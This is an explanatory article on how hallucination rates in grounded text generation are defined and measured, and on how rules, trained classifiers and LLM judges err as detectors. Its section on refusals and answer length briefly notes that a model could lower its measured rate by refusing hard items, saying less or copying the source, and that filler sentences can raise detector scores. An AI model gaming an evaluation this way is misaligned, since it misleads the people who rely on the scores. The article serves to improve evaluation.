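# Measuring the hallucination rate of grounded text generation, and how the detector affects the result

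## Grounded answers, unsupported statements and automatic detectors

In grounded (or open-book) text generation, a language model writes an answer or summary that should rest only on documents supplied with the request. Search assistants, company knowledge tools and legal research services work this way. A statement that the documents contradict or do not contain counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. The hallucination rate is usually the share of answers that contain at least one hallucination. Developers publish these rates on leaderboards to help customers choose between models. Most of the rates come from software that labels each answer automatically, not from people reading the answers. The software also makes mistakes, so a published rate reflects both the model's errors and the software's.

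### From documents to an answer

A common design is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. When a user asks a question, a search component picks out the most relevant passages from a collection of documents. The system places those passages in the prompt (the text that goes into the model) next to the question, and the model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) gives the writing step as a product of probabilities:

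$$P(A \mid Q, C) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(a_k \mid a_1, \dots, a_{k-1}, C, Q)$$

Here $Q$ is the question, $C$ is the retrieved text and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the tokens of the answer $A$. Every factor is conditioned on $C$, so the retrieved text can influence every token, but the formula does not rule out tokens with no basis in $C$.

In other grounded tasks, the user supplies the document, so no search is needed. Vectara, a company that sells RAG software and hallucination detectors, runs a leaderboard on which each model summarises more than 7,700 articles under an instruction to use "only the information in the given passage". *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark whose prompts are closer to office work. One prompt contains a text on how US courts treat federal marijuana prosecutions in states that allow medical use, an instruction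 not to use outside knowledge, and a question about what the First Circuit concluded. In all these cases, the supplied documents are the source, meaning the text that a checker compares the answer with.

Language models give far fewer wrong answers when they are supplied with a source. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, put 1,000 short factual questions to three commercial RAG products and to a language model with no documents. The model alone gave wrong answers about 56% of the time, compared with 2–3% for the RAG products. All three researchers are affiliated with CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the products, but that product did not get the highest main score, and they released their logs. The test was also close to a best case for retrieval because they had collected one web page per question, and 982 of the 1,000 pages contained the answer.

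Many more hallucinations remain on harder tasks, even with web search. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in difficult conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. The models were asked to cite sources for their factual claims, and an automated judge fetched and checked those sources, except in the programming tasks. Web search cut the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%. On legal questions, search did not lower GPT-5.2's rate (33.5% without it, 35.6% with it).

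On research questions, search mostly stopped GPT-5.2 from inventing papers, but the model still often made up the contents of papers it cited. The share of its claims with a bad reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share whose content the cited work did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Part of the reason is that many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found.

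Models can make unsupported statements even when the right text is in the prompt, and one reason is how they are trained. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a language model first learns to predict the next token in ordinary text, which rewards plausible continuations whether or not a particular document supports them. Later training can push the model towards its source, but it has other goals too. A related reason is that the source can conflict with what the model learned in training. *EvidenceRL* (2026) cites several studies in which models fell back on memorised associations when this happened.

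Retrieval can also introduce failures. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-step RAG systems, lists passages that are on topic but do not answer the question, documents that contradict each other, and models' tendency to overlook material in the middle of a long input. It also cites hallucination rates of up to 33% in legal research tools whose vendors had claimed otherwise.

### Faithful to the source, true in the world

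An example in Vectara's blog post *Correcting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* shows that a true statement can still be a hallucination if the source does not support it. The source is one sentence saying that Angela Evelyn Bassett, born August 16, 1958, is an American actress. A small model, Falcon-7B-Instruct, wrote that she is best known for *Black Panther* and *A Star is Born*. Bassett acted in *Black Panther* but not in *A Star is Born*. The source mentions neither film, so both credits are hallucinations, and a checker given only the source cannot tell which one is true.

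*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses "faithfulness" for consistency with the source and "factuality" for agreement with real-world facts. The *Black Panther* credit is factual but unfaithful. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker hypothetical example, in which a passage states that water has a smell. A summary that said "water is odorless" would then be a hallucination, while a summary that repeated the passage's error would be faithful.

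(The vocabulary is a trap here. Leaderboards for grounded generation often report a "factuality rate", meaning one minus the hallucination rate. Despite its name, that number measures faithfulness.)

The distinction matters because a model can be good at grounding its answers in a supplied document but poor at answering factual questions from memory, or the reverse. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models on both. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on grounding and 30.7% from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on grounding and 57.1% from memory. The grounding score also fails responses that dodge the user's request, so it doesn't measure faithfulness alone, but such a large reversal is hard to explain by dodging alone.

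Do Rosario's team found the same gap by accident. For 18 of their questions, the collected web page did not contain the answer, so a system that relied on its documents should have declined to reply. Over three runs (54 trials), the Gemini product answered 53 times, and 33 of those answers were correct. An ordinary accuracy test would have counted all 33 as successes. Do Rosario and colleagues class all 53 as "grounding violations", their term for answers without support in the documents, and reserve "factual hallucination" for wrong answers.

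### Contradicted or merely unsupported

Unfaithful statements can be intrinsic or extrinsic hallucinations, a distinction that goes back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material in the source, while an extrinsic one adds material that a reader could not infer from it. The paper's running example is a news article about the choice of Zac Goldsmith as a candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary called Sadiq Khan, a likely rival, a "former London mayor". This is intrinsic, because the article mentions both Khan and the office but doesn't say he held it. Another system gave Goldsmith the first name Nigel, which is extrinsic because the name appears nowhere in the article.

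The article does not rule out an earlier term for Khan, so the intrinsic error in that example does not directly contradict it. Ji and colleagues later defined the two types more strictly, and their definitions are more useful for a checker. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, as when the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021. Extrinsic hallucinations are statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

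Even the stricter line is not always easy to apply. The Bassett summary, for example, calls her a "45-year-old". By her birth date, Bassett was 45 only between August 2003 and August 2004, long before *Black Panther* reached cinemas. But the source does not include today's date, so a checker who takes the date into account will find the age contradicted, while one who uses only the source will find it unsupported. This disagreement does not affect a rate that counts both kinds.

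Whether to count both kinds is a real dispute. Maynez and colleagues themselves favoured tolerance: a summary may draw on background knowledge if the result is true and the summary is better for it, as a good sports report draws on knowledge of the game. Their own data gave little comfort to that view. Annotators marked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, from four systems and from the BBC's journalists. Between 63% and 72% of each system's summaries contained an extrinsic hallucination, against 17–20% with an intrinsic one, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false. (The journalists' sentences went beyond the articles about as often, at 73%, because each had served as the introduction to its article and carried facts that the rest did not repeat. The researchers presumed those additions to be true.)

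The 33 correct answers out of 53 in the 2026 test suggest that unsupported additions are now true much more often than they were with the models of 2020, at least for public facts of the kind found in training data. Do Rosario and colleagues expect models to invent details about contracts or medical records, where they would have no correct memory to draw on, but did not test this. The stricter rule, which counts everything unsupported, has a clear advantage for measurement because anyone can apply it using only the source and the answer, without researching whether each addition is true.

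### Why software does the checking

Applying the rule by hand is slow. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check ten model responses to research questions, which contained a little over 120 claims (single factual statements). This took around ten hours because the students had to understand the cited papers before they could judge the claims. Maynez's team used 500 of the 11,334 articles in their test set because human judgments on the full set would have cost too much.

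At an hour per response, one person would need about four years of full-time work to check the 7,700 summaries that Vectara collects from each model. News summaries are easier to check than research answers, so the work would surely take less time than that, but the leaderboard covers dozens of models and changes whenever a new one appears.

A person's reading does not settle the matter by itself either. Bao and colleagues recruited eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, to check a set of deliberately difficult summaries. When the annotators worked independently, even specialists missed hallucinations, and agreement was in some cases no better than chance. Agreement rose substantially only after a second round, in which they discussed their differences.

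Careful human annotation under a stated definition is the standard, but researchers can afford it only for samples. For everything else they use a detector, which is any automatic procedure that labels an answer or a claim as supported or hallucinated. A detector can be a small model trained for the purpose or a general language model prompted with instructions. The true rate is the share of answers that careful human annotation would flag, and the measured rate is the share that the detector flags.

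### The four outcomes of a detector's decision

A detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a detector and ran it on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a benchmark in which people have marked the unsupported passages by hand. Comparing its labels with the human ones gives these counts:

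| | Detector flags the answer | Detector does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans found a hallucination | 740 (true positives) | 203 (false negatives) | 943 |
| Humans found none | 176 (false positives) | 1,581 (true negatives) | 1,757 |
| Total | 916 | 1,784 | 2,700 |

"Positive" here means "flagged as hallucinated". Some benchmarks use the opposite convention. In the FACTS papers, a positive is an accurate response, so a "false positive" is a hallucinated response that was judged accurate, which would be a false negative in the table above.

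Sensitivity, which many papers call "recall", is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, here 78.5% (740 of 943). Specificity is the share of supported answers that it does not flag, here 90.0% (1,581 of 1,757). Both ratios are needed to judge a detector, because one that flagged every answer would have perfect sensitivity but a specificity of zero. The figures in the table come from the best of five training runs, so they somewhat overstate the method's typical performance.

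The detector flagged 916 of the 2,700 answers in this test, a measured rate of 33.9%. According to the human labels, 943 answers contained hallucinations, a rate of 34.9%. The two rates are close even though the detector labelled 379 answers wrongly, about one in seven, because its 203 misses and 176 false alarms nearly cancelled out. They did so because roughly a third of these answers contained hallucinations. If the answers had come from a model that hallucinated much less often, the same detector would have had few hallucinations to miss and many supported answers to flag by mistake, so the measured rate would have been well above the true one.

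To interpret a hallucination rate on a leaderboard, a reader needs to know what its publishers counted. Counting answers gives a different rate from counting single claims, and counting only contradictions gives a different rate from counting everything unsupported. The reader also needs to know which detector the publishers used, how often it flags supported statements and misses unsupported ones, and whether it helped to shape the answers before scoring them, for instance by marking passages that an editing system then removed.

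## Deciding what counts and what to divide by

A hallucination rate is a fraction. Before running a detector, evaluators have to decide which statements count towards the numerator and whether the denominator is the number of prompts, answers or claims. These decisions can change the rate a great deal, even when everyone agrees on what each answer says and what its source supports.

### Five rates from the same ten prompts

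Suppose a tester gives a model ten prompts. The model refuses one and answers the other nine, and its answers contain 50 claims in total. Three answers contain hallucinated claims: 4 of 8 in the first, 1 of 4 in the second and 1 of 2 in the third. The other six answers have six claims each, all supported by the source.

Let $n$ be the number of answers, $k_i$ the number of claims in answer $i$, and $h_i$ the number of those claims that are hallucinations. The answer-level rate, the pooled claim-level rate and the mean per-answer claim rate are then:

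$$R_{\text{answer}} = \frac{\#\{i : h_i > 0\}}{n} \qquad R_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_i h_i}{\sum_i k_i} \qquad R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{h_i}{k_i}$$

The answer-level rate counts an answer with one hallucination the same as an answer with ten. The pooled rate weights every claim equally, so longer answers affect it more. The mean per-answer rate weights answers equally instead, so one error in a two-claim answer counts as much as four errors in an eight-claim answer.

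| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled claims | 6 / 50 | 12% |
| Mean per answer | (4/8 + 1/4 + 1/2) / 9 | 13.9% |
| Prompts that led to a hallucination | 3 / 10 | 30% |
| Answers given that contain a hallucination | 3 / 9 | 33% |
| Prompts that led to a hallucination or a refusal | 4 / 10 | 40% |

The last three rows differ only in how they handle the refusal. Counting it as a success gives 30%, excluding it gives 33%, and counting it as a failure gives 40%.

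The most useful rate depends on the consequences of a mistake. If one invented precedent would ruin a legal memo, the answer-level rate is more relevant. If an editor will check every statement anyway, the pooled claim rate gives a better idea of how many corrections to expect.

Claim-level rates also depend on how the tester splits answers into claims. The answer in Vectara's Angela Bassett example has two sentences. One gives her age and the two film credits, and the other repeats both credits and calls her an American actress, which is the only supported claim. A tester who counts every claim each time it occurs finds five hallucinations in six claims (83%). Merging the repeats gives three in four (75%), and labelling whole sentences gives two in two (100%). The answer contains a hallucination under all three methods, so the answer-level rate does not change.

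The choice between pooling and averaging also matters when a benchmark covers several tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a second Vectara leaderboard, which uses a judge called FaithJudge. To label a reply, FaithJudge uses other models' replies to the same source, along with human labels for them, as examples. It failed 39 of the 511 replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a pooled rate of 7.6%. But the rate was 25% on one set of difficult summaries and under 1% on question answering. The difficult set was half the size of the others, so giving all four task sets equal weight would raise the overall rate to 9.8%.

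### Longer answers fail more often

The answer-level rate has a weakness of its own, which is that it rises with the length of the answers. If each claim independently has a probability $p$ of being a hallucination, the probability that an answer with $k$ claims contains at least one is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being hallucinated, 9.6% of answers with 10 claims will contain at least one hallucination, as will 26% of answers with 30. A model that writes three times as much will therefore score almost three times worse on this measure, although its individual claims are equally reliable.

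Real errors are not independent, since a model that misreads a passage may draw several wrong conclusions from it. In the ten-prompt example, the formula with $p$ = 12% predicts hallucinations in about half of the nine answers. Only a third contain any, because one answer has four of the six errors. Such clustering weakens the length effect but does not remove it.

Vectara tells models to keep each summary to at most 20% of the article's length, but models can write much less. It publishes the average length of each model's summaries. On the current leaderboard, hallucination rates tend to rise with article length. Longer summaries may explain part of that rise, though long articles are probably also harder to summarise accurately.

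A model can lower its answer-level hallucination rate by saying less, and an editing system can lower it by deleting sentences. Copying from the source can also lower it. Tamber and colleagues concede that a model that reproduced all or part of the article would technically avoid hallucination.

The formula also applies to a detector's false alarms if the detector checks claims one at a time. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of supported claims. An answer with 20 supported claims then has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm, so a model that never hallucinated would get a measured rate of 33% on such answers. To keep false alarms to 5% of fully supported 20-claim answers, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one supported claim in 390.

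Jacovi and colleagues saw an increase of this sort when they tried out prompts for the judges of FACTS Grounding: GPT-4o wrongly failed about 1% of accurate responses when it judged each response as a whole, and 17% when it labelled every sentence. (The sentence-level prompt also demanded stricter evidence, and it caught far more of the real hallucinations.)

### Refusals and replies that say nothing

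Vectara calculates its hallucination rate only over the articles that a model summarised, which corresponds to the 33% in the ten-prompt example. A summary counts as hallucinated if the company's detector scores it below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Vectara separately reports the share of articles that the model summarised, which it calls the "answer rate". Readers need both figures because a model could lower its hallucination rate by refusing the difficult articles. Vectara's chart of the 25 best models includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95%.

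This approach needs a way to recognise refusals. The original leaderboard identified them by length and, according to Tamber and colleagues, tracked the share of replies with five words or fewer. Vectara's current prompt tells models to refuse with the sentence "I am unable to summarize this text", which has seven words, so the old rule would miss it.

Incomplete replies raise a similar problem. When Vectara tested its correction model, it left out about 100 incomplete replies from Falcon-7B-Instruct. If a model tends to give incomplete replies on the articles it handles worst, leaving them out makes the model look better than it is.

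For simplicity, Tamber's team instead counts a reply as a hallucination on the FaithJudge leaderboard if it fails to summarise the article meaningfully. The same refusal would therefore be excluded from the rate on Vectara's other leaderboard but raise the rate on FaithJudge.

FACTS Grounding also fails unhelpful replies, but it checks for them separately. Judges first decide whether a response is grounded, and a single ungrounded claim fails the whole response. They also decide whether it is "eligible", meaning it does enough to address the user's request. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the reply says only that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document supports this statement, so there would be no reason to fail it under Vectara's rule, but under the FACTS rule the reply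 is ineligible and counts as inaccurate.

In the original benchmark, Jacovi and colleagues disqualified a response only if all three judges found it ineligible. This lowered the models' average scores by between 0.4 and 2.9 percentage points and reversed the order of the top two. Gemini 1.5 Flash led Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental by 85.8% to 85.6% before disqualification and trailed it by 82.9% to 83.6% afterwards. Both gaps are well within the margins of error, so the reversal is little evidence of which model is better. Cheng and colleagues kept the eligibility check in the 2025 version, with two newer judges.

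A single denominator is not enough when the source covers only part of a question. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) ran a pilot in November 2026 with three-part questions. One question asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the course requires, and whether an average of 70% is enough. The supplied material covered one, two or all three parts. Mohammadi divided unsupported claims about uncovered parts by the number of uncovered parts, and errors about covered parts by the number of covered parts. The two rates distinguish a model that guesses too much from one that withholds too much, whereas a combined rate could be the same for both.

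These rates exclude refusals, so that a model would not look careful merely because it refused often. Llama 3.1 8B made unsupported claims about 161 of the 178 uncovered parts that it did not refuse, or 90%. It refused another 22, and counting those as correct withholding would have lowered the rate to 81%.

The instruction in the prompt mattered far more. The 90% figure comes from a prompt that only introduced the text as reference material. When Mohammadi added a sentence telling the model to answer only from that material and to point out any gaps, Llama's rate fell to 6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 71% to zero. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the publisher also states what instructions it gave the models.

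### Unwanted, benign and questionable

The numerator is harder to settle, because people disagree about which unsupported statements are bad enough to count. Bao and colleagues dealt with this in FaithBench by giving their annotators three labels for hallucinations:

- **Unwanted:** a clear hallucination that the passage contradicts, or that is neither supported by the passage nor true.
- **Benign:** a clear hallucination that a reader would accept, because world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it.
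- **Questionable:** a statement that some people would call a hallucination and others would not.

In their examples, if the source says that penguins cannot fly and the summary says "no birds can fly", the summary's claim is labeled unwanted. If the source mentions President Biden and the summary calls him Joe Biden, the added first name is labeled benign. If the source says that a train was 2 hours 45 minutes late and the summary says "almost 3 hours", the rounding is labeled questionable.

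A summary can contain several of these, and it takes the worst label that any annotator gave to any part of it. Unwanted is the worst, followed by questionable and then benign. A publisher can then report three different rates for the same model. These are the figures for four of the ten models, with their ranks in brackets:

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
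| GPT-4o | 40.0% (1) | 53.3% (1) | 66.7% (2) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% (2) | 53.3% (1) | 61.3% (1) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.0% (3) | 54.7% (3) | 68.0% (3) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% (3) | 61.3% (4) | 82.7% (7) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B have the same rate of unwanted hallucinations. But Claude often added material that the annotators considered acceptable, and it drops to seventh place if that material counts as hallucination. Each model wrote only 75 summaries, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. The rates are also much higher than they would be on ordinary articles, because Bao's team picked passages on which detectors disagreed.

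The rate also depends on how the annotators' labels are combined. Across all ten models, 57% of summaries are unwanted if one annotator's verdict is enough. The figure is 53% by the counts of Tamber and colleagues, who used the worst label that a majority of the annotators supported. Counting all three labels raises these rates to 77% and 73%.

The annotators agreed fairly well on the clear cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance, was 0.75 for telling unwanted summaries from consistent ones. It fell to 0.68 with benign as an additional category, and to 0.58 when the labels were grouped as acceptable (consistent or benign), questionable and unwanted. This is an argument for publishing the unwanted rate, since it is the rate other annotators would be most likely to reproduce. The drawback is that checkers need outside knowledge, as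 they do under any rule that excuses true additions.

### Disputed cases

World knowledge is hard to exclude completely, because nobody can read a text without using some. Vectara's prompt includes the instructions "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." The judge prompt that Jacovi and colleagues chose for two of their three judges allows world knowledge only if it is "truly trivial". People will disagree about what is trivial. In one FaithBench example, the source names the director and screenwriters of *Finding Dory* but never calls it a film, and the annotators labelled the word "film" benign. In another, the source reports 77,984 confirmed cases across China and other countries as of 22 February 2020. The summary says that these were cases of a disease, and Bao and colleagues list this as unwanted, reasoning that nobody could infer it with certainty. Most readers would find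 the second inference at least as safe as the first.

Arithmetic is easier to settle. If a source gives tuition as £18,000 and living costs as £12,000, an answer might give the total as £30,000. That number isn't in the source, but definitions that ask what a reader could infer will count it as supported. Jacovi and colleagues avoided the issue by removing prompts that required mathematics. Other benchmarks need an explicit rule, because a strict detector may flag the answer if the total doesn't appear in the source.

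Answers can also go wrong by making the source's wording stronger. According to Mohammadi's source material, many job sites prohibit bots, but a model asked about the sites' terms answered with an unqualified "no". Another answer gave 6.5 as the score needed, although the material gave it as the requirement for most programmes. Most of the failures that remained after he added the source-only instruction were of this type. He counts them as unsupported claims, and FaithBench similarly classes changing "the Earth was believed flat" to "the Earth was flat" as unwanted. Under Mohammadi's rules, a hedged claim still counts as a claim, so "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" makes a claim about X.

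Metrics should not penalise a model for honestly saying that the document does not cover something, but some do. The faithfulness score in RAGAS, an open-source evaluation toolkit, is the share of a reply's statements that the supplied text supports. Mohammadi ran it on 20 replies he had labelled by hand, 15 with an unsupported claim and five without. All 20 scored below 1, and no cut-off would have separated the five clean replies from the others. RAGAS had counted advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and the sentence "I don't have that information" as unsupported.

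When any score below 1 counted as a hallucination, RAGAS agreed with Mohammadi on 15 of the 20 replies, the same number as a detector that flagged everything would have. His own judge, which had rules for withholding, agreed with him on 19. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5, so the difference probably comes mostly from the rules rather than the model's ability. The test was small, and Mohammadi wrote both the labels and the judge's rules, which gives his judge an advantage. He concludes that a metric like RAGAS, which measures whether a reply stays within its context, is unsuitable where withholding is sometimes the right response, but he does not consider the result a flaw in RAGAS.

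The FACTS judge prompt has a separate label for sentences that need no support, such as greetings, opinions and disclaimers. Exempting all disclaimers goes slightly too far, because some make claims about the document. For example, "The document does not give the fee" is false if the fee is on page two. Mohammadi records such cases as unnecessary withholding. It also seems reasonable to call them hallucinations, since the source contradicts them.

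The last disputed case is when a model correctly fixes an error in the source. Suppose a student's essay calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period, and a teacher asks a model to summarise it. A summary that calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period is true, but it hides the student's mistake from the teacher. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, tested how often this happens by replacing names of people, places and other entities in 1,000 Wikipedia texts with plausible wrong ones and checking whether models restored the originals.

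In summaries, GPT-4o replaced the wrong name with the right one in just over 5% of cases, about twice as often as the smaller GPT-4o mini. The rate was nearly 12% for names in the first quarter of a text and about 1% for names in the last. Telling the models to use only the given text roughly halved the rates for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The denominator of these percentages includes names that the summary never mentioned. The GPT models' summaries left out more than half of the altered names, so the share of corrections was considerably higher among names that did appear.

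There is a good case for counting these corrections as hallucinations. Li and colleagues point to law, medicine and research, where a reader may need to know exactly what a document says, including its mistakes. Models can also be wrong about what needs correcting. One FaithBench passage describes the drummer of Rage Against the Machine and, separately, a German heavy metal band called Rage. Mistral-7B confused the two bands and wrongly claimed that the passage was incorrect to call Rage German.

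### A definition to adopt

The following definition counts everything that the source does not support, and it settles the disputed cases in advance.

A claim is a hallucination if the source contradicts it, or if a careful reader could not derive it from the source. The reader may use the ordinary meanings of words, logic and arithmetic, but may not add outside facts, however well known.

- True additions and true corrections count. Annotators mark them as true, so that the tester can also publish a rate without them.
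- A calculation counts if the result is wrong or if it uses a figure that the source does not give. Rounding does not count if the wording makes it clear, as in "almost 3 hours".
- A claim counts if it is stronger than the source, for example if it says "all" where the source says "most".
- A statement that the source does not cover something counts only if the source does cover it.
- Greetings, opinions and advice do not count unless they state a fact.

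The headline rate is the number of answers with at least one hallucination, divided by the number of answers given. Refusals and replies too vague to be useful do not count as answers, but a correct statement that the source lacks the requested information does. Alongside the headline rate, the tester publishes the share of prompts that received no answer, the pooled claim-level rate, the average number of claims per answer and the instruction given to the models. In the ten-prompt example, the hallucination rate is 33%, with 10% of prompts unanswered, 12% of claims hallucinated and an average of 5.6 claims per answer.

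## How detectors decide: rules, trained classifiers and language-model judges

Once a tester has decided what counts as a hallucination, a detector has to apply that decision to thousands of answers. Some detectors follow fixed rules about words and numbers. Others are small classifiers that learned from labelled examples, or general language models that follow written instructions. A newer kind uses the internal activity of a second model as it processes the answer. Each kind tends to make its own mistakes, and an invented example shows most of them. The source is two sentences long:

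> Arden Foods sued Belmont Dairy in March 2021 over a late delivery. A judge in Leeds dismissed the case in 2022 and ordered Arden Foods to pay costs of £40,000.

The answer has four sentences. Two of them are hallucinations under the strict definition, which counts everything that the source does not support:

| Name | Sentence in the answer | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | A court threw out a lawsuit about overdue goods. | Supported |
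| Reversal | Belmont Dairy sued Arden Foods in March 2021. | Hallucination |
| Near-copy | Arden Foods had to pay £40,000. | Supported |
| True addition | Leeds is a city in England. | Hallucination |

### Matching words, names and quotations

The simplest rule measures how many of a sentence's words also occur in the source. A slightly stricter version counts pairs of neighbouring words.

| Sentence | Words found in the source | Word pairs found in the source |
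|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (supported) | 2 of 9 (22%) | 0 of 8 (0%) |
| Reversal (hallucination) | 8 of 8 (100%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Near-copy (supported) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| True addition (hallucination) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

The reversal gets the best score on both counts because it only rearranges words from the source. The paraphrase scores poorly because it reports the same events in different words. Any cut-off strict enough to flag the reversal would also flag the other three sentences.

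Giving more weight to word order doesn't solve the problem. ROUGE-L, a score from research on automatic summaries, uses the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. That sequence covers 63% of the reversal and 83% of the near-copy, so a cut-off between those scores would separate them. But the correct sentence "Belmont Dairy was sued by Arden Foods in March 2021" would score only 50%, less than the false reversal.

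Later measures compare meanings instead of exact words. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. BERTScore does this for individual words, so "lawsuit" can count towards the score where the source has "case". This raises the paraphrase's score, but the reversal is still very similar to the source because it's about the same companies and the same dispute.

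Another rule checks only names, numbers and dates. For reworded sentences, *What Makes a Good Paraphrase* (2023) describes a simple version that extracts these items with the language-processing library spaCy and looks for exact matches. In the example, this rule flags the true addition because "England" is not in the source. It passes the near-copy, and it passes the paraphrase because that sentence contains no names, numbers or dates. It misses the reversal because both company names and the date are in the source.

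Exact matching raises a false alarm when an answer writes "£40k" for "£40,000", or when it correctly adds up two figures. Looser matching misses more errors. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that an invented entity can look supported because some of its keywords occur in the retrieved passages. For example, a made-up company called "Leeds Dairy" would pass a check that looked for each word separately if "Leeds" and "dairy" both appeared somewhere in the passages.

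Quotations allow the strictest check, a search of the source for the exact words between the quotation marks. This reliably catches invented quotations, but it raises false alarms over an ellipsis, a changed capital letter or a different style of apostrophe unless the tester standardises these first. It also doesn't check anything outside the quotation marks, so it would pass 'The judge "sued Belmont Dairy"' even if the source says someone else sued.

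Despite these faults, rules are useful for checking quotations or figures. They give the same result every time, run on an ordinary computer at almost no cost, and fail in ways a tester can predict. Their flags are also easy to confirm, since anyone can search a document for "England". But a hallucination rate based on word overlap alone would mostly measure how closely a model copies the source document.

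### Classifiers that learned from examples

An entailment classifier estimates whether one text implies another. Researchers originally built such models for natural language inference, a task in which the model classifies whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For hallucination detection, the source is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. Under the strict definition, both "contradicts" and "neither" count as hallucination, so the detector needs only the probability that the source implies the claim.

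In principle, this approach classifies all four sentences correctly, because the source implies the paraphrase and the near-copy but not the reversal or the true addition.

Early detectors reused entailment models largely because few human-labelled hallucinations were available for training, as Tamber and colleagues explain. One of them, SummaC, compares the sentences of a summary with the sentences of the document and combines the scores. AlignScore extended this approach by training on several related tasks and comparing larger chunks of text. MiniCheck addressed the shortage of data by training on examples of hallucinations that GPT-4 wrote.

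HHEM is Vectara's own detector. Its open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, has 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while large language models have many billions. Vectara trained it on RAGTruth's training set and other data, but has kept most of the details confidential.

Many of these models can take in only a limited amount of text, so the detector has to split long sources. Let $d_1, \dots, d_K$ be the chunks of the source, $c_1, \dots, c_m$ the claims in the answer, and $s(d, c)$ the model's score for how well chunk $d$ supports claim $c$. A common way to combine the scores is:

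$$\text{support} = \min_{j} \; \max_{k} \; s(d_k, c_j)$$

The detector gives each claim the score of its best-supporting chunk, because one supporting passage is enough, and gives the answer the score of its least-supported claim, because one unsupported claim makes the whole answer count as hallucinated. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) notes that MiniCheck keeps the highest chunk score, and it applies the same rule to HHEM for sources above 8,192 tokens.

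Splitting the source fails when a claim combines facts from different chunks. Suppose the detector cuts the example source after its first sentence. The first chunk then says that the lawsuit was about a late delivery, and the second says that a judge dismissed the case. Neither chunk supports the whole paraphrase, so the detector wrongly flags it as a hallucination.

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, measured this effect by running the same seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck on whole documents and on chunks of about 500 tokens. It labelled claims as supported 6% less often on average when given chunks. The change was largest for claims whose matching words in the source fell into different chunks. On 8 of 11 datasets, over 10% of these claims went from supported to unsupported.

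One remedy is to check each claim twice. The method in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) first compares each claim with overlapping chunks of the source, then checks it against the full source, using the first result as guidance.

#### Surface cues

Trained classifiers share some of the weaknesses of word overlap, though in a milder form. Godbole and Jia tested three versions of MiniCheck and two GPT models on claims sorted by the proportion of their word pairs that occurred in the source. In summaries and long answers, the detectors caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap. They also tended to flag supported claims with low overlap.

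Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested whether surface cues affect detectors' scores. They edited summaries with known errors and compared the effect of correcting the errors with the effect of harmless changes. Adding random sentences from the source often raised a detector's score at least as much as correcting the error, even though the error was still there. MiniCheck's score often fell when a rewording introduced a negation without changing the meaning. Most of the detectors also gave higher scores to summaries with empty filler sentences at the end. A GPT-4o-mini judge was much less sensitive to all of these changes.

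They also tested QuestEval, an older method that uses question answering to compare a summary with its source. A method of this type might turn the reversal into the question "Who sued Arden Foods?" and look for the answer in the source. QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve when people corrected the errors.

#### Tagging individual tokens

LettuceDetect, a text-reading model fine-tuned on RAGTruth's hand-marked answers, works at a finer scale. It processes the source, question and answer together and gives each token of the answer a probability of being hallucinated. In the example, it would ideally highlight the swapped company names and the words "a city in England". Testers usually score a whole answer by its highest token probability, so one suspicious word can be enough to flag a long answer.

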